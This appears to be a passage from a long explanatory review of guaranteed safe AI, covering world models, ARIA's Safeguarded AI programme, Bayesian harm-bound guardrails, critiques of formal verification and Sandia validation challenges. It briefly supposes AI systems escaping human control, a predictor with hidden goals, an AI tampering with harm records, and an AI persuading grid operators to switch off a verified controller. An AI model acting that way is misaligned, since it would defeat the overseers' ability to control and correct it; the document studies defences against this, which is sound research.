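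The warehouse robot shows how a backup can make verification easier. Its backup controller only brakes, and the proof shows that braking is enough if the nearest worker is at least 5 metres away. Suppose the robot checks the distance every half second, and that it and a worker can approach each other by at most 2 metres between checks. The robot can then let the main controller continue if the worker is at least 7 metres away, and must otherwise brake. The designers must verify the brakes, the sensor and this rule, but can leave the main controller unverified, provided a limiter keeps the robot from exceeding 2 metres per second.

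This design works because a stationary robot is safe. Many systems have no comparable safe state. An AI system that manages an electricity grid can't safely shut the grid down, and one that has given somebody harmful advice can't undo the advice's effects by switching to a backup.

### What a dangerous AI's competence would show

Sceptics say that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that in many of the most worrying scenarios guaranteed safe AI is meant to prevent, an AI system escapes human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which would require it to predict how the world will respond. If AI can become dangerous in this way, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

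The argument works against someone who fears such an AI and also thinks the world is hopelessly unpredictable. But it shows only that the knowledge could exist somewhere, and a guarantee requires it in a form that people can check. A dangerous AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. People could ask the AI to write it down, but they would have to trust a dangerous system to leave nothing out.

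The AI also needs to know less than its guards do. It can choose a plan that depends only on things it predicts well, and correct course when something unexpected happens. The guards need a model that covers every plan the AI might choose.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may still be possible. The rules of chess fit on a page, even though a program that plays chess well may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Similarly, describing the world may be easier than understanding an AI that acts in it. This is plausible for machines and for physical processes with known laws, but less so for persuasion or politics, where nobody has written down the rules.

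They also answer that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can object to an assumption written in a model but not to one hidden in training data. However, making the assumptions explicit doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### How ARIA's programme turned from physical systems to software

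The largest test of these ideas was to be the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models on which the proofs depended. By its end, the programme was to show in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, that AI with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing operations. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems.

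ARIA began looking for physical applications in August 2024. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, with a second phase of more than £8 million planned for two to four of them. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using the technology in practice by 2028. ARIA wanted fields that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", which excluded problems with unsolved science or extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, so even the original plan avoided the hardest extrapolations. ARIA also excluded verified software, because AI researchers already thought that was possible.

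In 2025 ARIA cancelled its competition for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. Applications had been due by 1 October. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought that many of the abilities the grant was supposed to produce would probably arrive soon without it, and that more likely than not no applicant would be chosen. ARIA decided instead to broaden its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof to cover software and hardware as well.

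Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple, who became its technical advisor. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped the planned second phase for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show a safer way of releasing AI than general access to a chatbot, but AI had advanced faster than it projected, and companies had already made high-risk systems openly available. Ammann adds in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and has moved the £18 million to the toolkit.

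Software suits this approach because it operates in a limited environment. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that an attacker who can only send bits through wires has a limited set of options, which designers can in principle describe completely. This leaves out attackers who trick employees, tamper with suppliers or exploit the physical behaviour of a chip. ARIA also accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. It therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams would build and verify a system for six weeks, then independent specialists would attack it for a week. The attacks test the assumptions behind the proofs, which the proofs themselves can't do. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects.

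Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. According to the ARIA call, people needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. On a large benchmark, general-purpose language models could by 2025 write programs with proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, but only 27 per cent in another. If AI takes over finding proofs, the world model remains the harder part. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

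ARIA let the first ten or so physical projects finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is working with companies to build and test products. According to the project list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, its theorists are still looking for ways to soundly overapproximate a wide range of systems. Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools improve, using a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. He has also left open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

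ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly and cyberattacks had become urgent, not because a world model had failed, so its decision isn't evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But it cancelled the phase that would have put a verified controller into a working grid or supply chain, where engineers could have counted how often the real system behaved in ways the model had ruled out.

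## The view that a learned model can report its own ignorance

Nobody can write down the rules by which patients, markets or voters respond to an AI system's advice, so a world model for such cases would have to be learned largely from data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed with several groups of colleagues that an AI should learn many possible models instead of one. A guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action, would then block any that is too likely to cause harm according to the models that remain plausible.

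### Weighing whole theories against the data

In this proposal, a theory *T* gives a probability for every observation the system might make, and for harm following from each action. Oliver and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to estimate constants inside fixed equations. Here the equations themselves are uncertain, so the system applies the theorem to whole theories:

*P*(*T* | *D*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*D* | *T*) / Σ *P*(*T′*) × *P*(*D* | *T′*)

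*P*(*T*) is a theory's prior probability and *D* is the data. The sum runs over all candidate theories, so the results always add up to 1.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out Bengio's research plan, contrasts Bayesian systems with neural networks trained in the usual ways. Many explanations often fit the training data equally well, and a network can score just as highly by relying on one of them as by considering them all. If an action is harmless under that explanation but deadly under another that fits just as well, the network may confidently predict that it is safe. A Bayesian system takes both explanations into account.

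The theories should then disagree more in unfamiliar conditions. The data count against theories that predict badly where there are observations, so the remaining theories make similar predictions there, but they can still differ elsewhere. A wide spread of predictions can therefore be a warning that conditions are unfamiliar, provided that the candidate theories were varied enough to begin with.

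### The harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that draws on a set of theories, one of which is correct, though it isn't known which. Following the majority could underestimate the probability of harm, because most of the theories may be wrong. If the guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any theory gives, the true probability can't be higher. But a large set will usually include a theory that absurdly overestimates the harm, so the guardrail also has to consider how plausible each theory is.

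The quantity they bound is the probability of harm, according to the true theory *T\**, if the AI takes a particular action in a particular context. Write *h*(*T*) for the probability of harm under theory *T*. In their first result, the guardrail picks the cautious theory *T_c* for which *P*(*T* | *D*) × *h*(*T*) is largest. Once there are enough data for the true theory to be the most probable one,

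*P*(*T\** | *D*) × *h*(*T_c*) ≥ *P*(*T_c* | *D*) × *h*(*T_c*) ≥ *P*(*T\** | *D*) × *h*(*T\**)

The first step holds because no theory is more probable than *T\**, and the second because *T_c* has the largest product. Dividing by *P*(*T\** | *D*) shows that *h*(*T_c*) is at least as large as *h*(*T\**).

This result requires independent observations from a single unchanging source, and theories that predict different observations. Extrapolation can violate the second condition. If two theories agree at every tested temperature and differ only at 1,200 degrees, no number of tests at the tested temperatures will make the true one more probable than the other.

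Their second result needs neither condition. The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the running total, including its own. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest value among the theories it keeps, as long as

*α* < *δ* × *P*(*T\**)

where *P*(*T\**) is the prior probability of the true theory. This holds for every context, including contexts unlike anything in the data. Such a strong result is possible because the true theory is assumed to be on the original list, and that theory is already right about what happens at 1,200 degrees. The data only help to shorten the list. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no *α* meets the condition and the guarantee disappears.

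### Three theories of the metal part

Suppose a guardrail checks whether a customer can use the metal part at 1,200 degrees, and blocks any use with more than a 10 per cent chance of failure. It has test results up to 800 degrees and three candidate theories, the third of which is true. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the test results | Probability after the tests | Chance of failure at 600 degrees | Chance of failure at 1,200 degrees |
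|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat doesn't weaken the metal | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Heat weakens it gradually | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1% | 4% |
| Heat weakens it gradually, and it creeps above 900 degrees | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1% | 90% |

The tests count heavily against the first theory but can't distinguish between the other two, which make the same predictions below 900 degrees. At 600 degrees, all three theories give a chance of failure of 1 per cent or less, so the guardrail approves the part. At 1,200 degrees, their estimates range from 0.1 to 90 per cent, which correctly indicates that the system doesn't have enough information to predict failure there. The guardrail blocks the part whether it uses the weighted average of 35 per cent or the highest estimate.

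If nobody had thought of the creep theory, the same tests would give the first theory a probability of 0.14 and the second 0.86. At 1,200 degrees, the average chance of failure would be 3.4 per cent, and the figure under the most cautious remaining theory would be 4 per cent. The guardrail would therefore approve a part whose true chance of failing is 90 per cent.

More tests below 900 degrees would make the system more confident without correcting its error. If a second round gave the same probabilities as the first, the probability of the gradual-weakening theory would rise from 0.86 to 0.98. Bayes' theorem compares the candidates only with each other, so one can approach certainty just because the others fit the data worse. The credibility test that Oliver and colleagues apply to each measurement could show that every candidate fits badly, but here the gradual-weakening theory fits all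 the measurements.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a system never settles on one theory, however much data it sees. A coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, which give heads a probability of *p* and of 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.6 and 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds in favour of the first theory are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the system is 98 per cent sure of it. If 45 are heads, the system is equally sure of the other. As the tosses continue, it will swing for ever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

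### The price of caution

Even if the true theory is on the list, its prior may be tiny. The 2025 research plan favours simple theories by halving the prior for every extra bit needed to write a theory down, so 10 extra bits divide it by 1,024. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the creep law takes 10 more bits than gradual weakening alone. Tests below 900 degrees can't offset this penalty, because both theories fit the results equally well. The average chance of failure at 1,200 degrees is then about 4 per cent, and the part passes. A preference for simple theories is sensible in general, but here it lowers the probability given to any process that starts outside the tested conditions.

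Using the most cautious plausible theory avoids this only if *α* is small enough. For the guarantee to hold with 95 per cent probability, *α* must be below 0.05 × 1/1,025, or about 0.00005. Nobody can calculate this limit in a real case, because it depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. A very small *α* also lets in many far-fetched theories, including some under which harmless actions look dangerous.

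Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game in which an AI repeatedly chooses one of ten levers on a machine. The average payout of each lever depends on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 candidate theories, all with the same prior. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with a very small *α* rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the AI earned very little. With *α* close to 1, explosions were frequent. A guardrail that averaged over the theories allowed no explosions when the permitted risk was low, but many when it was higher.

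With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless *α* is below about 0.001, so it did not cover the less restrictive guardrails. The true theory was also always among the candidates, so the experiment shows what is lost by being cautious but not what happens when none of the candidates is true.

Caution does help with one problem that ordinary data can't solve. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. Their predictions match while the records are accurate, so the data can't show which theory is right. But if *α* is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the guardrail also counts tampering with the records as harm, it can block the first attempt, even with no examples of tampering in its data. The disagreement between the theories works as intended in this new situation because somebody had thought of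 both.

### Scientist AI

The 2025 research plan calls for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. One part would propose theories of cause and effect, and the other, a neural network, would estimate the probability of any answer by approximately averaging over those theories. People could use it for research or as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. The researchers would first adapt existing language models and later train a new system from scratch.

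*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and only an altimeter. Nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. More computation brings the network's answers closer to the correct Bayesian probabilities, but those depend on the data and the prior and can still be wrong about the world.

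As a partial remedy, the plan would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. The example of the metal part then looks too pessimistic, because metallurgists know about creep, and a system that had learned from their work should consider it even if the engineer's program left it out. A broad collection of theories could therefore guard against overlooking a process that somebody already knows about, but it can't be relied on to include one that nobody has described. According to the plan, researchers had so far tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields.

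Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, which is that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals of its own. Their design treats most text as evidence that someone made a claim, and estimates separately whether the claim is true. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. They prove that, at any stage of training,

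probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar error scores, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. The proof assumes that such a *C* exists and then takes a few lines. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

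To show why *R* might be small, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

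The argument covers errors in approximating the Bayesian probabilities, but not a missing theory. If none of the theories includes creep, a predictor can approve every hot part and still get a perfect score in training. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the Bayesian probabilities, not to the truth, and that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, and warn that a predictor may be overconfident in rare cases, much as scientists were overconfident in established theories before experiments tested them under new conditions.

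Two of their requirements matter most for extrapolation. The first is that the candidates include a correct model of the world. They defend this by pointing out that the system can express theories in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which covers every known scientific model. But a system that can express a theory may still fail to find it or give it enough weight. The second requirement is that the same causal laws govern the past and the future. This is reasonable for physics, but it doesn't ensure that past data have revealed the laws that will matter.

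LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an introduction to a podcast interview, Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The same introduction reports that critics doubt the approach would be so reliable in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

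### The alternatives nobody listed

Like the engineer's error term, a learned distribution over theories can't predict creep if none of its theories include it, and its predictions beyond the data depend largely on its starting assumptions. In the table, the odds of gradual weakening against creep are 3 to 2 both before and after the tests. But the distribution has an important advantage, because its theories can include different processes, whereas an error term usually varies one component of a single model.

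*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the harm bound, asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The engineer would face this difficulty when checking that the list includes the true theory. To be certain that one of the theories is right about 1,200 degrees, the engineer would already need to know what happens at that temperature.

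Dalrymple and colleagues consider handling both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and uncertainty that they can't a key challenge for world models. One response is to add a theory that "something else happens" and specify how likely harm is under it. If that probability is 100 per cent everywhere, the guardrail will block the part at 600 degrees as well as at 1,200 for as long as the theory remains plausible. The probability could instead rise with distance from the tested conditions, but then somebody has to decide how to measure that distance, a problem that the National Research Council called unsolved in 2012.

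## The view that the open-ended world cannot be modelled well enough

Sceptics doubt that anyone can model bodies, minds and societies well enough for a safety proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, expect people to write adequate world models for many systems, and Bengio hopes machines can learn much of what people can't write down.

### What a proof leaves out

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) raised a similar doubt in *The Limits of Correctness*, decades before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI. In October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar was in fact picking up signals reflected from the rising moon. Smith sees no reason to think that a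 proof of the program's correctness would have prevented the alarm. The designers could have proved that the program handled radar signals exactly as their model required, but they had left out the moon.

A proof of this kind compares a program with a specification, and the specification may be wrong too. In Smith's example, a programmer asks for two numbers whose product is 14 and gets 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1, the program can answer −1 and −14. Smith would therefore say that such a proof shows "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

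The program and the specification also share a model of the world, and no step of the proof compares that model with the world. For example, traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal may not detect a bicycle. Smith thinks simulated tests have the same weakness, because the tester builds the simulation from a model too. Smith said in 1985 that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

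Engineers can now measure the mismatch between a model and reality under tested conditions, for instance with Roy and Oberkampf's area metric. But measurements at a few points don't prove that the model matches reality, so Smith's argument still applies to the metal part at 1,200 degrees.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that Smith generalises too far. Finding the largest common divisor of two small whole numbers is a purely mathematical task, so engineers can specify a program for it without modelling the outside world. They can allow for broken hardware by proving that either the answer is right or the chip is faulty. They can also account for people by proving that an aircraft behaves safely if the pilot follows the manual.

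Ladkin accepts that somebody still has to find out whether pilots follow the manual, and that designers may be unable to establish precisely whether a missile-warning system does what its users intend. Ladkin says the interesting question is which kinds of system can be proved correct. An AI that advises the public is very different from the divisor program, because its safety depends almost entirely on what people do with the advice.

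The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in a column that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, which suggests that Smith was right about where systems fail. The blogger egdaylight connects her column with Smith's paper.

### Why the gravest risks are the hardest to model

In 2024, Andrew Dickson used this kind of argument against guaranteed safe AI. He points out that structural engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail but treat the result as an estimate, not a guarantee.

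Formal verification has helped with some physical machines, but only with part of the problem. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used it to check every state that the landing-navigation system's logic could reach. This ruled out certain design errors, but it proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50 to 40 per cent.

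Companies have also invested heavily in self-driving cars, but none sells a car with a proof that it won't crash. The sensors are noisy, and the designers can't even say in advance how many people and vehicles will be nearby.

Dickson expects the gravest AI risks to be even harder to model. For example, Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless to people would require simulating its effects on the body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and the harm might take years to appear. Even if every human cell were as simple as that one, simulating a body for one year would take nearly a billion billion times as much computation. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. When Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the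 whole brain, the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

A modeller of misinformation has no equations to start from. A user might post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller wouldn't know whose minds to include in the model. It is also unclear what the safety specification should forbid, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

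Some supporters of world models set themselves an equally large task. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model for controlling AI must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that developers must build it from symbolic rules or established software methods, because otherwise they can't prove that it has useful properties. This requirement excludes neural networks, which Bengio's proposal relies on.

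### What engineers have and social modellers lack

An engineer predicting how a metal part will behave at an untested temperature has several advantages over someone predicting how people will respond to an AI. The table compares these advantages with what is available for markets, institutions and persuasion.

| Advantage with the metal part | Markets | Institutions | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
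| Conservation laws restrict what can happen | Accounts must balance, but prices can still collapse | Laws and procedures, which people can break or rewrite | No known equivalent for beliefs |
| Engineers can repeat experiments on near-identical samples | Small trials, but not a financial crisis | Occasional trials of single rules | Trials of single messages, but not of years of influence |
| Engineers can list most of the inputs that matter | Some prices and quantities, but not every rumour | Written rules, but not every custom | Almost anything the listener knows or hears |
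| The metal doesn't react to predictions about it | Traders act on forecasts | Officials and lobbyists adapt | Listeners may resist once they know somebody is trying to persuade them |

Markets come closest to having a conservation law. Somebody buys every share that somebody else sells, so a simulation with more shares sold than bought must be wrong. But this rule holds whether the price is £100 or £10, so it doesn't help predict the price. In the terms of Oliver and colleagues, the reliable theory determines very little, and the prediction depends almost entirely on an embedded model of how traders behave.

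Researchers can also run experiments on persuasion. They can show a message to 10,000 people, compare their opinions with those of 10,000 others who haven't seen it, and repeat the trial a month later. This measures the message's average effect over a short time, which may reveal little about the effect of an AI that talks to the same people every day for ten years. Researchers also can't rerun an election to see what would have happened without the AI.

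Engineers don't have complete lists of inputs either. A simulation of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore under wind and road traffic would not have included the container ship that lost power in 2024, hit a pier and caused the bridge to collapse. But an engineer who thinks of ships can apply a force to the pier and calculate what happens, whereas a modeller who thinks of "trust in the courts" must still decide how to measure it and what it affects.

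Social customs may have no single correct model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), two language models were given the same description of a robot arranging the seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh, and they produced different world models. Evaluators often score a world model against a reference version, but the paper warns that correctness can be "genuinely indeterminate". Guests may reasonably disagree about the proper seating plan, whereas a test at 1,200 degrees can settle whether the metal creeps.

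People's reactions cause a further difficulty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that people near a robot change what they do in response to its movements, so a model of those people has to include these responses. Repeated loading can weaken metal, but the metal weakens in the same way whether or not anybody has predicted it.

Designers can sometimes allow for people's reactions without predicting them. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a clear side road will take 10 minutes. If 1,000 drivers believe the prediction and take the road, it fills up and the prediction becomes false. The designers could instead calculate the longest delay if any number of the 1,000 drivers take the road. They don't need to know what the drivers are thinking, because each driver either takes the road or doesn't, and 1,000 cars can occupy only so much of it. Nobody can list everything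 people might do after reading persuasive advice, so designers can't calculate the worst outcome in the same way.

### Bounds that need less data

Nora Ammann, of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, answered Dickson and other critics in 2025. Ammann argues that designers who need only a bound, such as a temperature below 50 degrees, may not need complete data about the starting conditions.

The mass on a spring shows how this can work. If nothing adds energy to the system, its total energy can't rise above the initial amount *E*:

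½*mv*² + ½*kx*² ≤ *E*

Here *v* is the speed of the mass, *x* is its displacement and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. The first term can't be negative, so the displacement can't exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 3 and an energy of at most 24, the mass stays within 4 units of the centre. The engineer doesn't need to know where it started or how fast it was moving. But the argument depends on conservation of energy, and no similar law is known for persuasion.

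Ammann also gives a practical example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, and the robot could then beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified how large the error from this simplification could be. The robot's success therefore shows that a crude model can be good enough to act on, but not that anyone could prove it safe.

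A guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson replies that the limit would have to be extremely low for the most serious threats, because people or AI systems would be searching for any weakness. A DNA synthesis machine that produced a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time would not be acceptable. Dickson suspects that even a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would require a model almost as detailed as a guarantee with nearly 100 per cent confidence would.

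Ammann adds, like Dalrymple and colleagues, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. This is a good answer to someone who would rather rely on testing alone, but a weaker one to Dickson, who objects mainly to calling the result a guarantee.

Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson doubts that it will soon make models much easier to build, whereas Ammann expects it to suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples. AI can already do much of the programming. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But Claude had an existing toolkit to reproduce. There is no equivalent for a model of public opinion, so building one would still require evidence about people, even if AI sped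 up the programming.

### An approved list for DNA synthesis

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks critics have misunderstood the proposal. He argues that if a system guarantees a property, there is a proof of it, and people would benefit from having that proof, so designers should choose systems whose safety they can prove. He doesn't claim that formal methods can secure every safety property somebody might want. However, the proof has to start from assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and finding the right assumptions is the difficulty that Smith described.

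The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows how much it matters which system is modelled. In 2023 Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson took this to require a proof that the DNA itself could not harm people, and concluded that it was far beyond current biology. Omohundro explained in 2025 that they had meant a simpler proof, in which the designers would show that the machine could make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Comparing a requested sequence with a list is an ordinary computing task, so nobody would have to simulate a human body.

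This answers Dickson's suspicion that any useful guarantee would need an enormously detailed model. But the board must still decide which sequences are safe by expert judgement rather than proof, and scientists who need a new sequence must wait for approval.

Dickson also objects that a proof may describe a machine perfectly without showing that the physical machine, which could have a hidden flaw or a backdoor, matches the description. Omohundro's solution is hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, which protects against the kinds of tampering its designers modelled. The proof still depends on a model of part of the world, but that part is now a machine that engineers can build and inspect.

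Ammann suggests a more ambitious safeguard that would reject any sequence that might help a virus enter human cells. It would be deliberately overcautious and would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that this is too hard at present. Even if it worked, a virus could harm people without infecting them, for instance by destroying crops, so the designers would need further rules.

### Power grids but not chatbots

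Ammann agrees with the sceptics that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for some problems. It works best in the well-understood, predictable fields that ARIA's programme first looked for, such as electricity grids and supply chains. ARIA also names clinical trial design. Ammann doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. The approach is also less suitable when the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless their differences average out across a large group.

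Smith had made a similar distinction in 1985. Designers have the best chance of modelling what Smith, following the computer scientist Terry Winograd, called "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. They are much less likely to succeed with negotiation or teaching. For example, a telephone company can predict how many calls people will make, but not what they will say.

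The two sides therefore agree about much of what is feasible. Ammann wouldn't use the method for chatbots, so Dickson's argument about misinformation doesn't count against it, and Dickson accepts that formal verification can improve the software in power plants. They still disagree about biology, and about how far people's behaviour can be kept out of the systems that look suitable.

An electricity grid shows why the second disagreement matters. Suppose a million homes each have a 2-kilowatt kettle, which is on 5 per cent of the time. If people use their kettles independently, total demand will average 100 megawatts and usually stay within 1 megawatt of that. But if half of them switch their kettles on when a popular television programme ends, demand will reach 1,000 megawatts. It can never exceed 2,000 megawatts, because there are only a million kettles. Designers can rely on that limit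 without a theory of human behaviour, but it is 20 times the average. If they rely on the average instead, they must assume that nothing will make people act together, and an AI could make people act together by sending the same advice to every household.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), the software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that sound bounds will be tight enough to be useful, and objected in 2025 that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters.

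Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together prevent a great deal of harm, especially by protecting critical infrastructure from hostile people and AI systems. This is a good reason to verify a power grid's controls even if nobody can verify a chatbot. But verification protects the grid only against the kinds of attack in the model. For example, a valid proof about the controller won't protect anyone if an AI persuades the grid's operators to switch the controller off.

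## How extrapolated engineering predictions fared when checked

Engineers can check whether extrapolation works by submitting a prediction before anyone runs the experiment, so that they can't tune the model to the result. Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, say that developers usually test their methods on cases whose outcome they already know. Sandia National Laboratories has organised several blind tests, mostly on metal structures. Morris, Pyrak-Nolte and colleagues, in *The Damage Mechanics Challenge Results*, describe one on a printed, rock-like material.

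### Six answers about the same tanks

Sandia held a workshop in 2006 to compare validation methods, using three problems in structural statics, structural dynamics and heat transfer (Hills, Pilch and colleagues, 2008, *Validation Challenge Workshop*). The statics problem was to find the probability that part of a loaded frame would move vertically by more than a set limit (Babuška, Nobile and Tempone, 2008, *Formulation of the Static Frame Problem*). Researchers had to calibrate the stiffness of the frame's material, use further experiments to decide whether to reject the model, and then judge whether the frame complied with the rule on this movement. Five solutions used different methods and reached significantly different results.

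A later challenge, in 2014, was closer to a real engineering decision. In it, a fictional company owns 450 tanks of pressurised liquid. None has failed, but one exceeded a safety specification in a routine test, and the company wants to know whether to replace the tanks.

*The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Workshop* (Hu, 2014) describes the evidence the teams were given. The company cut up the suspect tank to test its metal. It measured how far the walls moved under pressure on two neighbouring tanks in a laboratory, and on four more in service, under moderate pressure and with liquid inside. The teams also received a simulation that left out the tanks' end caps and treated each tank as uniform, and they weren't allowed to change it. They had to predict the probability that the stress in a tank's wall would exceed the strength of the metal at extreme levels of pressure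 and liquid. Nobody had measured the stress at any level, so the teams had to extrapolate to a new quantity as well as to new conditions.

Hu (2015) reports six groups' answers in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*. The table's last column shows how many tanks would fail on average if the company loaded all 450 to that level.

| Group | Predicted probability of failure | Expected failures among 450 tanks |
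|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0075 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.0068, with high uncertainty | 3.1 |
| C | Between 0 and 0.0034 | 0 to 1.5 |
| D | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, with 99 per cent confidence | Practically none |
| E | 0, with low confidence in the simulation | None |
| F | No prediction, because the data were too poor | – |

Group A's probability of failure is 15 trillion times group D's. The teams had measurements of the metal's strength from only ten places on one tank. Those measurements can't show directly that failure is as rare as group D calculated, so group D's figure must depend heavily on the assumed shape of a probability curve far from the data.

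Roy and Oberkampf belonged to the team that gave the range from 0 to 0.0034. *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) explains that the team extrapolated the model's error, much as in the wind tunnel example. The team knew nothing about corrosion or wear in the rest of the fleet, and preferred a wide range to assumptions it couldn't defend. The challenge defined safe operation as a probability of failure below 0.001. The team's range extended both below and above that limit, and the team concluded that the tanks were unsafe.

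Participants were split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision, according to Hu's poster about the exercise, *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, which compares the five published responses, notes significant differences in how the teams approached every activity, from calibration to validation.

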